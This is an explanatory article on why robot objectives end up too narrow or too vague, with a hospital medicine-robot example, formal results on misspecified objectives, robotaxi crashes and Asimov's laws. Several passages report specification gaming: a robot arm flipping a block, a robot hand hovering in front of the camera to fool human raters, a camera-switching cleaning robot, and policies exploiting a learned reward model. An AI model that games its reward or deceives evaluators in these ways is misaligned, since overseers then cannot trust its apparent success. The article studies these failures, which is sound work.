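# Specifying the purposes of autonomous robots: avoiding purposes that are too narrow or too vague

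## What it means to give a robot a purpose

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in pursuit of an objective without a person directing each move. Examples include self-driving cars, pavement delivery robots and camera drones that follow a walker. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a university textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), contrasts such machines with factory welding robots. Engineers arrange the factory so that the welding robot meets few surprises. An autonomous robot meets situations that nobody listed beforehand, and it has to act in them using whatever description of its job people have given it.

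A robot's purpose is what its designers or users want it to do, learn or avoid, stated without reference to a particular place. This usage follows *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes the human's purpose from the robot's internal version of it and from the concrete goals that would fulfil it in a given building. A purpose is too narrow if it leaves out things that people care about and the robot can affect. It is too vague if it does not determine which of the robot's possible behaviours count as success. Designers easily make both mistakes, and often make one while correcting the other.

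### A medicine robot and the people around it

One example is a hospital robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. It is a wheeled cabinet with locked drawers, and it shares the corridors with nurses, patients and a cleaning robot.

More than one person helps set the robot's purpose. The manufacturer's engineers build in requirements that should hold in any hospital, such as not running into people. The pharmacy manager decides what this particular robot is for. Baldassarre and colleagues allow for the same division, in which a designer may want the robot never to hurt anyone, whatever its use, while a user wants particular results from it. The nurses who use the robot unlock its drawers, take out the medicines and send it back.

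Patients in the corridor did not choose the robot and do not use it, yet a patient may break a hip if the robot clips their walking frame. The cleaning robot, which came from another company and has its own purpose, leaves wet floors behind it. So most of the people at greatest risk from a badly worded purpose had no part in writing it.

### From a wish to a run down the corridor

Several steps lie between what the pharmacy manager wants and what the robot does, and something can be lost at each one. The manager starts with a wish, much of which they would never think to mention. The part they put into words is the written purpose. Engineers turn those words into a formal objective that a computer can calculate. A planning or training program then works out a policy from the objective, and running that policy in a real corridor produces a trajectory.

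*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) groups these steps into three. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is what the designer builds into the system, and the revealed specification is what the system actually does. The paper gives the example of a robot that should move a mug within a certain time without breaking it or anything else. The designer might write a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalises slowness and a wrong final position. This formula is only a measurable proxy for what the designer wants. The robot could satisfy every term by putting the mug down in the right spot and on time, but hard enough to crack it.

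The later steps have standard names. A *state* is the situation at one moment as the robot's software represents it, including position in the corridor, speed, battery level and distance to the nearest person. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as slowing down, turning or unlocking a drawer. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. Part of a policy might be "if someone is within two metres, slow to walking pace". A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, such as this morning's trip to Ward 4, including twenty seconds of waiting for the lift. Gammelli and colleagues write a trajectory as (x₀, u₀, x₁, u₁, …, x_T), where x stands for states and u for actions.

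A *reward function* is a formula that scores each step of a trajectory. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the medicine robot gets a reward of −1 for every second before it arrives, and γ is 1. In one run, the robot travels at full speed, passes within a hand's breadth of a patient, and arrives in 90 seconds. In another, it slows down behind the patient and takes 110 seconds. The totals are −90 and −110, so the first run scores 20 points higher, because the formula counts only time and not the patient's fright.

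A *constraint* is a condition the robot must not violate, whatever it would gain by doing so, such as never coming within half a metre of a person. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the usual formal treatment, in which the environment returns a cost signal separate from the reward, and a policy is allowed only if its accumulated cost stays at or below a set limit. If every second spent within half a metre of a person has a cost of 1 and the limit is zero, the 90-second run is not allowed, however well it scores.

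Constraints cannot do the whole job, though. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes transient goals, which are finished once the robot reaches them, from invariant goals, which it must respect all the time. Invariant goals ensure no progress. A medicine robot that never leaves its charging dock keeps the half-metre rule perfectly. (Which parts of a wish to write as rewards and which as constraints is a design decision in its own right.)

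Some recent robots use vision-language-action models, which Gammelli and colleagues describe among the newer approaches. These trained systems combine camera images, language and other inputs to produce the robot's actions. A robot of this kind can take an instruction in ordinary words, so nobody has to write a new formula for each errand. The model still interprets the instruction, but it does so internally, where the pharmacy manager cannot read the interpretation.

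### Where the problem comes from

The claim that a machine can have a purpose, in a sense an engineer could use, goes back to the Second World War. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Wiener and Bigelow drew on that work in a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

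In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) call behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they mean a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They count a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as purposeful because the goal is part of how the machine works. They exclude a clock because it runs towards no final condition, even though its designer had a purpose. They also exclude a gun, which serves whoever fires it and can just as well be fired at random.

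"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls its own definition of purposeful behavior "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept because it is useful. The reason it gives comes from physiology. Someone who decides to drink from a glass of water selects a purpose, and the muscles carry it out without separate commands. People hope to use autonomous robots in the same way, choosing the purpose and leaving the movements to the machine.

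The essay understates the problems caused by the words "may be interpreted". Suppose an observer watches the medicine robot reach Ward 4 in 90 seconds along an empty corridor. Its objective might be to save time, to save battery by taking the shortest route, or to arrive before nine o'clock. The run is consistent with all three. They would lead to different behavior only when a patient steps out of a doorway, and what the robot does then depends on which objective the engineers wrote down.

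Rosenblueth and colleagues gained precision by concentrating on negative feedback, in which a machine measures how far it is from the goal and acts to reduce the gap. A machine that repeatedly overshoots and corrects too hard will swing more and more widely and miss. Better engineering of the feedback fixes this failure of control, but it can't fix a badly chosen goal. A target-seeking machine with perfect feedback will still steer towards the wrong ship if that ship is its goal.

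Wiener took up this second kind of failure seventeen years later in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). By then, a learning program could beat its own programmer at checkers after ten to twenty hours of play. Wiener considers a person and a machine working towards a common purpose that the person has communicated incompletely. If the machine also acts too fast and irrevocably for anyone to step in, people need to make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want. He gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

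Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (preface dated 1963) retells a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple wish on a magic talisman for £200. The money arrives as compensation for their son's death in a factory accident. Wiener writes that such magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected automation to be just as literal. A machine programmed to win a war game will do so even if that means exterminating its own side, unless its programmed definition of victory includes survival.

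Fairy tales and an imaginary factory are weak evidence, and Wiener's worst cases assume that nobody can intervene. A robot that delivers medicine and has a stop button is a milder case, but a nurse has to be there to press the button, and she may not have time before the robot hits a patient's walking frame. Wiener also explained well why the problem had seemed harmless before. An inadequate view of human purposes did little damage while machines were too limited to act on it. A human porter who is told to hurry can fill in what the instruction leaves out.

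Wiener's remedy is harder to accept. He argued that a goal-seeking machine will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it to, and that in designing it we must foresee every step of the process. Yet a page later he pointed out that failsafe devices are of very little value against dangers nobody has recognised. Conditions added to a purpose have the same limitation. The couple in "The Monkey's Paw" could have asked for £200 and their son's safety only if they had thought of the danger at the factory.

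### "Minimise delivery time" and "help the ward run smoothly"

Suppose the pharmacy manager's first attempt is "minimise delivery time". This purpose is definite, because an observer with a stopwatch can say which of any two runs was better. It is too narrow because it leaves out everything else in the corridor: the patient with the walking frame, the noise outside bedrooms at night, and the floor that the cleaning robot has just washed.

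Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a racing car that must complete a lap in the shortest time while staying on the track. The cost depends only on the finishing time, so the best solution lies at the limits of the constraints, with full throttle and the sharpest possible steering. They remark that this may not make for a comfortable ride, though the car has not malfunctioned. They also note that some performance criteria follow directly from the problem, such as reaching a destination in the shortest time, while someone has to design others, such as driving comfortably for the passengers. This difference is probably much of the reason people specify speed.

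The manager's second attempt is "help the ward run smoothly". This leaves out very little that matters, but it gives the robot almost no guidance. If no nurse is free, should the robot wait by the desk, where it blocks the way, or leave and bring the medicines back late? Should it give way to the cleaning robot? Two nurses could watch the same run and disagree about whether it succeeded, without either being wrong. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) treats uncertainty about what a system ought to do as a problem of vagueness, and looks for it in design, training and deployment. For the medicine robot, this means that the questions remain open after the manager approves the purpose. An engineer settles some of them by choosing numbers, and the rest are settled by how the robot behaves on the ward.

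A purpose can be too narrow and too vague at once. "Deliver medicines efficiently" is too narrow because it covers only deliveries, and too vague because it leaves unclear whether efficiency means saving time, electricity or nurses' attention. But the obvious way to fix either fault tends to cause the other.

If the manager adds the half-metre rule to the narrow purpose, the objective still rewards speed, so the robot scores best by passing people at exactly half a metre, as fast as it can go. The rule also makes the robot stop where the corridor is too tight to pass at that distance, perhaps in front of a team running to an emergency. The manager can add an exception for emergencies, then a speed limit near people, then a rule about beds, but each addition covers only a case that somebody thought of. A general clause, "and do not disturb patients", covers the cases nobody listed, but it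 is too general to decide them. For example, it does not settle whether a quiet motor outside an open door at three in the morning is a disturbance.

Making a vague purpose testable can make it too narrow. To test "smoothly", the hospital has to choose something it can measure, such as whether medicines arrive within ten minutes of the order, and the purpose is then about delivery times again. Rudner and Toner describe the same problem in organisations without robots. Leadership wants employees to understand a topic better, so it requires everyone to attend a training once a year, and employees sit through the session but mostly ignore it.

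How serious this problem is depends on the robot's surroundings. Gammelli and colleagues use a finite state machine, a table of hand-written rules, to specify a gate that lifts for cars. The gate has four states and five possible inputs, which make twenty combinations. The eight rules they print as representative include none for a car that arrives while the gate is coming down, but a designer can go through the remaining twelve combinations in an afternoon. A designer cannot do that for a hospital corridor, where ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the floor is wet or a bed is parked by the lift, give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give more than a million.

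Rewording a purpose can sometimes make it less narrow without making it vaguer. A nurse needs the medicine before the dose is due, and delivering it even earlier is worth little. "Arrive before the dose is due" is as easy to test as delivery time, and on most trips it removes the robot's reason to race a patient to the lift, although it still doesn't mention the patient.

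## How a purpose turns out too narrow

The purpose "arrive before the dose is due" doesn't mention the patient. That omission starts to matter when the robot can do better on what the purpose mentions by using up something the purpose leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically how bad the result can get.

### A robot that knows only part of what people want

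In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each measuring one attribute that people care about. People's true utility, U(s), goes up whenever any attribute goes up. The robot's objective, Ũ, depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.

The world has two limits. Resources are finite, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C is a function that increases with every attribute. Once resources run out, increasing one attribute means decreasing another. Each attribute i also has a minimum value, b_i. The robot changes the state gradually, within these limits, until Ũ is as high as possible.

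Suppose the objective Ũ is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and the world settles in some final state z. Then, by Theorem 1, every attribute k that the objective leaves out ends at its minimum value, so z_k = b_k.

Suppose a robot has reached the highest possible score on an objective that doesn't include quiet, and quiet is still above its floor. The robot could then lower quiet slightly and use the freed resources to raise punctuality, which the objective does include. This would raise the score, because the objective counts the gain in punctuality but not the loss of quiet. That contradicts the assumption that the score was already the highest possible, so quiet must be at its floor.

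Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this is unsurprising, and that the final state may not even be bad, since a floor can be quite tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which it is bad, by showing that two statements are equivalent. The first is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states that are at least that good, {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}, is compact (closed and bounded). The second is that, for every u, every objective of the kind in Theorem 1 and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that, if the floor b_k is below B, complete optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or lower.

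Compactness here means, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, the robot will reduce people's utility to that level or lower, provided that one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

Part of the proof reuses the trick from Theorem 1. The acceptable states are the possible states that are at least as good as u, and compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest robot score. If we lower an unmentioned attribute of that state a little and raise a mentioned one, the new state scores higher than any acceptable state, so it cannot be acceptable. The possible state with the highest robot score therefore lies outside the acceptable set.

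### Four attributes on a hospital ward

Suppose people on the ward care about the number of deliveries, punctuality, clear corridors and quiet. Each has a score of at least 0. True utility is the sum of the four scores, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same two formulas for a system that recommends online content, where the attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being.

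The medicine robot's objective is the sum of the scores for deliveries and punctuality. The ward starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), which means few deliveries, many of them late, but clear corridors and quiet nights. For simplicity, we assume the robot raises the two scores in its objective together and lowers the other two together.

| Stage | Deliveries and punctuality, each | Clear corridors and quiet, each | Robot's objective | True utility |
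|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best state for people | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares add up to only 80 at the start, so the robot can first improve deliveries and punctuality without making anyone worse off. After that, it has to make trades. The early trades are good ones, since gaining a unit of punctuality requires giving up only about 0.6 units of quiet. At (5, 5, 5, 5) it requires giving up one unit, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) it requires seven. The robot still makes that trade because its objective doesn't include quiet. The last step raises the robot's score by one per cent and lowers people's utility by nearly two units. A pharmacy manager who looked only at delivery figures would see them improve throughout.

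Picking a different pair of attributes doesn't help. A robot that pursues only clear corridors and quiet ends up parked in its dock at (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07), and utility is again 14.1. A robot whose purpose mentions three of the four attributes does better here, ending with three scores of 5.77 and a utility of 17.3, which is below 20 but above the starting point.

This outcome is mild because the limit uses squares, so pushing quiet below zero would use up resources again and the robot has no reason to do it. Suppose instead that the limit is e^d + e^p + e^c + e^q ≤ 100, where the letters stand for the four attributes, and that the floors are at −100. Lowering quiet now always frees a little more. The best available utility is 12.9, but the robot with two mentioned attributes brings the ward's utility to about −192, and the robot with three brings it to about −89. The value of a nearly complete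 purpose therefore depends on how bad the one missing thing can get, and injury to a patient can get much worse than noise.

### When leaving something out is harmless

A narrow purpose leads to a bad outcome only when pursuing it means sacrificing something it leaves out. Until the robot has used up the spare resources, a narrow purpose works well. Leaving out things the robot can't affect, such as the price of the medicines, also does no harm. The model overstates the conflict in one respect, because every attribute in it competes with every other. On a real ward, some attributes improve together. When medicines arrive on time, nurses don't ring the pharmacy to ask where they are, and the ward is quieter.

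The bad ending also occurs only if the robot keeps optimising. If the robot in the example stops anywhere before (7, 7, 1, 1), people are still better off than when it started. A hand-programmed robot that cannot exceed walking pace may never get past (5, 5, 5, 5). A robot trained on millions of simulated trips could optimise the same written purpose much further, so a software upgrade can make an old purpose harmful even if its wording stays the same.

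Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that some omissions are safe for a while. They define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂s_i) ÷ (∂C/∂s_i), roughly how much people gain per unit of resources spent on it. In the ward example, sensitivity is 1/(2s_i). At the start it is 0.25 for punctuality and 0.08 for quiet, so the manager was right to ask for punctuality. Theorem 3 applies when the objective includes the J most sensitive attributes and values them as people do, and the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up omitted attributes only to make real gains in the included ones. Under these conditions, every gain in the robot's objective is also a gain for people, as long as the robot stays close enough to the starting state.

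The manager's purpose was right when it was written, but it becomes wrong once the robot reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal. This kind of change is one reason Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell want people to keep revising the objective. They also consider a robot that holds every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. In the example, that robot stops at 19.5, very close to the best possible result, but this approach requires identifying which attributes to hold still.

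The efficiency condition matters because a robot that would trade any amount of quiet for a slight gain in punctuality can do net harm from its first moment, and the only protection the model guarantees against such a robot is switching it off at once. The model also uses a single utility function for everyone, but a patient trying to sleep and a nurse waiting for insulin are unlikely to agree on how much quiet to give up for punctuality.

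### Neglect and loopholes

The robot in this model actually makes more deliveries, and more punctual ones. Its objective uses the true values of the attributes it mentions, so it can go wrong only by neglecting the others. But real objectives rely on proxies, and a robot can score well on a proxy without doing the job, as with the cracked mug.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, separated these two failures using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Neglect, which they call negative side effects, happens when the designer describes only one task and so implies indifference to the rest of the surroundings. The robot cleans the office but knocks over a vase because it can work faster that way. The other failure, which they call reward hacking, happens when a loophole in the objective lets the robot easily earn a high score without achieving what the designer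 wanted. If the designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera and get a perfect score while the office stays dirty.

An example of neglect is the medicine robot delivering on time but frightening a patient on the way. An example of a loophole would be hospital software that counted a delivery as complete whenever the robot's position matched Ward 4, because the robot could then enter the ward and leave with the medicine still in its drawers.

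Both purposes are too narrow, but they need different repairs. If a purpose leaves out something that matters, the designer can add it, though Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could list everything that, like the vase, needs protecting. They also expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, since people have usually arranged their surroundings the way they like them. If a purpose has a loophole, listing more things to protect doesn't close it. No rule about protecting patients would stop the robot from turning round at the threshold. The hospital has to measure something closer to what it wants, such as whether a nurse took the medicine out.

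### Loopholes that robots have found

In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues collected around 60 examples of AI systems that met an objective as written without achieving its purpose. In a well-known example from 2017, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to specify that the top face should be above the bottom face and that the bottom face should line up with the top of the blue block, conditions so obvious that few people would think to write them down.

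Another experiment from 2017 replaced the formula with human judgement. People watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and rated its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. In 2019, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulator's physics.

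Krakovna and colleagues argued that better technology will not eliminate these failures. They expected correct specification to matter more as learning algorithms improved, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss.

Recent evidence from a simulated robot arm supports them, and it is more worrying than the Lego case because the usual signs of trouble were missing. Engineers now often use a learned visual reward model to score a robot's attempt from camera images and the instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained the arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a reward model called Robometer. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the arm opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead used the simulator's record of whether the task was complete, successes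 rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

The trained policies were then tested on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. Before the extra training, the arm opened the wrong drawer and failed the task in 8.3% of trials. After training with Robometer it did so in 24.2%, against 10.0% after training on true task completion. The 14.2-point gap has a wide margin of error, from about 4 to 25 points, and the hardware test covered only one task. But the simulated results differed in the same direction, and a second reward model produced the same effect.

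Suppose training maximises the score but penalises the robot for straying from its initial policy π₀. The best policy then gives each trajectory τ a probability proportional to π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β), where r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the average for all trajectories. Robometer gave successful attempts 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was only 0.32 because most failures made no progress. Training therefore made both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common, in place of fumbled attempts.

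Nobody who made the usual checks would have noticed. Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, and the success rate went up. For a robot that carries several patients' medicines in separate drawers, a rising success rate would be poor comfort. (The same calculation can flag the problem before training begins.)

Loopholes also appear in systems that score something other than movement. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines models that take in both images and text, as many robot controllers do. Rewarding these models for using certain keywords as evidence could open new shortcuts, while rewards that tied the answer to its meaning helped close them.

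### Neglect in models that control robots

Modern models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and recent tests suggest that they often pick up facts such as the danger a microwave door poses to a cat. The tests also suggest that this knowledge often makes no difference to what the robot does, so a designer may still need to list things the robot must not break, such as vases.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) presents 91 simulated household scenes in which something in the room makes a harmless instruction dangerous. In one, the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. The paper tests twelve vision-language models that control a robot by calling motion tools. When asked directly, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the dangerous instructions risky, but when controlling the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of runs. Harm was most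 frequent when the danger appeared only in the image, not the text. In about half of the harmful runs, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

The same experiments included eight vision-language-action models, which almost never refused. They did little harm, but only because they could rarely carry out the tasks. Further training on the tasks made them do more harm, as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

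Mentioning a hazard works, at least when somebody knows which hazard to mention. In *IS-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated household tasks, GPT-4o completed 81.3% of tasks but only 33.8% of them safely. The models still had serious failures when given a general reminder to consider safety hazards. Prompting them to reason about safety step by step made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. When the researchers named the exact hazards, the more capable models could deal with them. GPT-4o is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence about current models, but the pattern is the same as in the 2026 scenes, where unstated dangers did the most damage.

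Neglect depends on the robot's surroundings as much as on the wording of its purpose. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about software agents that use tools such as email. An agent can complete an ordinary, well-meant request and, in the process, change something the user never authorised it to touch. The same instruction may be safe in one situation and damaging in another. For example, "Take this to Ward 4" is a complete instruction only while the corridor is empty.

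### Robotaxis after a collision

Laboratory scenes can exaggerate the problem, since researchers build them to contain a hazard. The clearest case from real streets happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses an investigation commissioned by Cruise to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her, trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

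The robotaxi was carrying out a safety manoeuvre. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the company designed its software to act after a collision "to minimize safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible". In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay put, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. This time the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact and pulled the car over.

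The rule for pulling over was too narrow, because it allowed the vehicle to begin moving without establishing where the pedestrian was. Perception failed too. The robotaxi had tracked her for more than half a minute and then lost her, although one of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. Koopman argues that, at the very least, the position of everyone nearby, including anyone who might be under the vehicle, should be unambiguous before it moves. The industry calls the state the robotaxi was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". The term is misleading here because it means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the least dangerous option for a person on the ground.

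Even when the vehicle stopped dragging her, the software was responding to a loss of traction rather than to her. Her body held back the left front wheel, and the wheel spun. If the software had not detected this and stopped the vehicle, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

A stopped robotaxi blocks a lane, and San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for stranded vehicles. Koopman suggests, without claiming to know, that this pressure may have encouraged a design that moved off so quickly. Waiting would have caused little delay, because remote staff connected to the vehicle within five seconds of the impact. The medicine robot will also need a rule for what to do after a collision. If its designers tell it to clear the corridor after any bump, it may try to move while a patient's hand is under its wheels.

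Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed the collision detection so that the robotaxi would stay still in the same circumstances. It estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is far too rare for a designer to count on encountering it in test drives. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased operations by then. In the incidents under review, Cruise vehicles had collided with pedestrians five times and had tried to avoid the collision each time.

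A similar case occurred on 8 May 2025, also in San Francisco, when a person on an electric scooter ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes the movement to a detection fault. At less than half a metre per second, the vehicle could lose track of someone lying next to it and start moving again. Zoox updated the software in all 270 vehicles. This was more purely a perception failure than the Cruise crash, but in both cases the vehicle treated not detecting a person as sufficient reason to move.

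Adding the missing item afterwards does not always solve the problem. In December 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled its software because its cars could slow or stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drive past it. Waymo's designers had evidently considered school buses, since the cars reacted to them, so this looks more like a failure to carry out the purpose than an omission from it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, and that in November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate.

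## How a purpose turns out too vague

Cruise's rule for pulling over after a collision was definite but failed because of what it left out. The purpose "Help the ward run smoothly" covers almost everything but is too vague to guide the robot. Four faults can make a purpose vague, and each needs a different fix.

### Four kinds of vagueness

Suppose the pharmacy manager tells the medicine robot to carry urgent medicines first. In a hospital, "urgent" may refer to an order that a doctor has flagged, a dose that is nearly due, or a patient who is very ill. Each meaning is fairly precise, but the robot could go to a different ward first depending on which one it uses, so the manager has to choose one.

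"Be quiet at night" doesn't have that problem, since everyone on the ward would agree which of two motors is quieter, but it lacks a threshold. One extra decibel never turns a quiet robot into a noisy one, so no level stands out as the limit. Somebody has to pick one, usually when an engineer writes the formula. Any limit will look arbitrary to a patient who can't hear the difference between a robot that just passes and one that just fails, but the engineer can still use it to choose a motor.

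A purpose can be too vague even when each of its requirements is clearly defined, if it does not say which one takes priority when they conflict. Suppose a robot must hand over each medicine within ten minutes of the order, and must let nobody except staff learn what a patient is taking. It reaches an unattended desk with one minute left. Calling out the patient's name and the drug would probably bring a nurse in time, but four visitors would also hear. Defining lateness and privacy more precisely would not help, because the manager never said which matters more. The manager could put privacy first, or decide how many minutes of delay to accept to protect it.

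The purpose "support the nurses" has no test of success. The hospital can record every trip the robot makes, but the records wouldn't show whether it supported anyone. The manager has to name something observable that would count as support, such as nurses no longer walking to the pharmacy.

Even then, the robot itself may struggle to apply the test. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics. Their Google DeepMind model, which plans a robot's steps, had to sort video frames into five levels of progress towards completing a task. It was right 57.4% of the time, better than competing models. Supporting a nurse may be harder to judge than tying a rubbish bag, because it may not have a recognisable visible result.

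### What Asimov's First Law leaves open

The best-known general purpose for robots comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". His First Law, which has all four faults, forbids robots to injure people or to let them come to harm "through inaction". The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders and the Third requires them to protect themselves, but each gives way to the laws above it.

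*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) examines what designers of a healthcare robot would have to decide about harm. It includes emotional, financial and reputational harm, and harm to a person's dignity, as well as bodily injury. A medicine robot that reads a prescription aloud in front of visitors doesn't physically injure anyone, so whether it breaks Asimov's First Law depends on which kinds of harm the law covers.

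The threshold for harm is also missing. In Hutler and colleagues' view, a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps someone's toe does no real harm, while a supermarket's cleaning robot that knocks away an elderly person's cane may cause a serious injury. A limit on the force of a bump wouldn't separate these cases, because the danger depends on the person. Whether a cut counts as an injury also depends on its purpose. A surgeon's deliberate incision would be an injury outside an operation, but an accidental nick in an artery is an injury even during one.

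The words "through inaction" are even vaguer. Somebody in a hospital is always about to come to harm, so a robot that took the clause literally would never make its deliveries. Staying in its dock would also violate the clause, because patients would miss their doses.

Hutler and colleagues want designers to draw a "sphere of responsibility" around the robot, based on its task and abilities. An eldercare robot that can't climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling the emergency services. Inside the sphere, doing nothing can amount to causing harm. If a surgical robot is supposed to remove a sponge from an incision but leaves it there, the robot has caused the infection that follows. Likewise, a medicine robot that stops halfway with a patient's insulin has caused the missed dose. If it passes a patient slumped against a wall,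 perhaps its designers should ask only that it call a nurse.

The First Law outranks the other two laws, but it doesn't rank harms against each other. If the robot stops to help the slumped patient, the late insulin may harm someone else, and if it drives on, the slumped patient may come to harm. Hutler and colleagues also object that the law blurs the duty not to cause harm with the duty to help, which medical ethics separates because they can conflict. A risky operation might save a patient's limb or leave the patient worse off, so the duty to help counts in its favour and the duty not to cause harm counts against it. The law also lacks a workable test of success, because showing that a robot allowed a harm through inaction would require knowing what would have happened if it had acted.

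Roboticists have objected to the First Law on more practical grounds. Robots cannot always recognise people or work out what they intend, so a robot could break the law without detecting that anyone was there. Computer vision has since improved enormously, but it still failed in the Cruise crash. Their second objection, which has held up better, is that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety, although legally a robot is a product. After an accident, people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to stop it.

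One proposed replacement therefore forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. A companion rule requires the robot to respond to people in a way that suits their roles, which raises the question of whether a robot in a hospital corridor should only avoid hitting people or also acknowledge them. "Highest standards" is hardly more precise than "harm", but the people who must follow the rule can look up the standards and argue about them before they deploy the robot.

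### What a language model does with a vague purpose

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote roboticists' 2009 reply to a question about building Asimov's laws into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" This difficulty was useful because a programmer who couldn't program "quiet" had to replace it with a number, which other people could read and object to.

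A vision-language model acts on a vague word without clarification. When the instruction doesn't determine which action to take, the model's choice depends on tendencies it acquired in training. Because the robot behaves sensibly most of the time, the pharmacy manager has no reason to suspect that the instruction left anything undecided.

The model could ask a person, but models are often bad at judging when to ask. In *HiL Bench*, a test of software agents, models completed 75–89% of tasks within three attempts when given complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide when to ask for missing information.

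Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, measured the defaults directly with their dataset RobotValues, which contains 8,707 household scenes in which a robot must choose between actions that serve different values. In one scene, a woman is crouching against a hallway wall, crying, and water has spilled on the floor. The robot can clean the slippery floor or try to comfort her.

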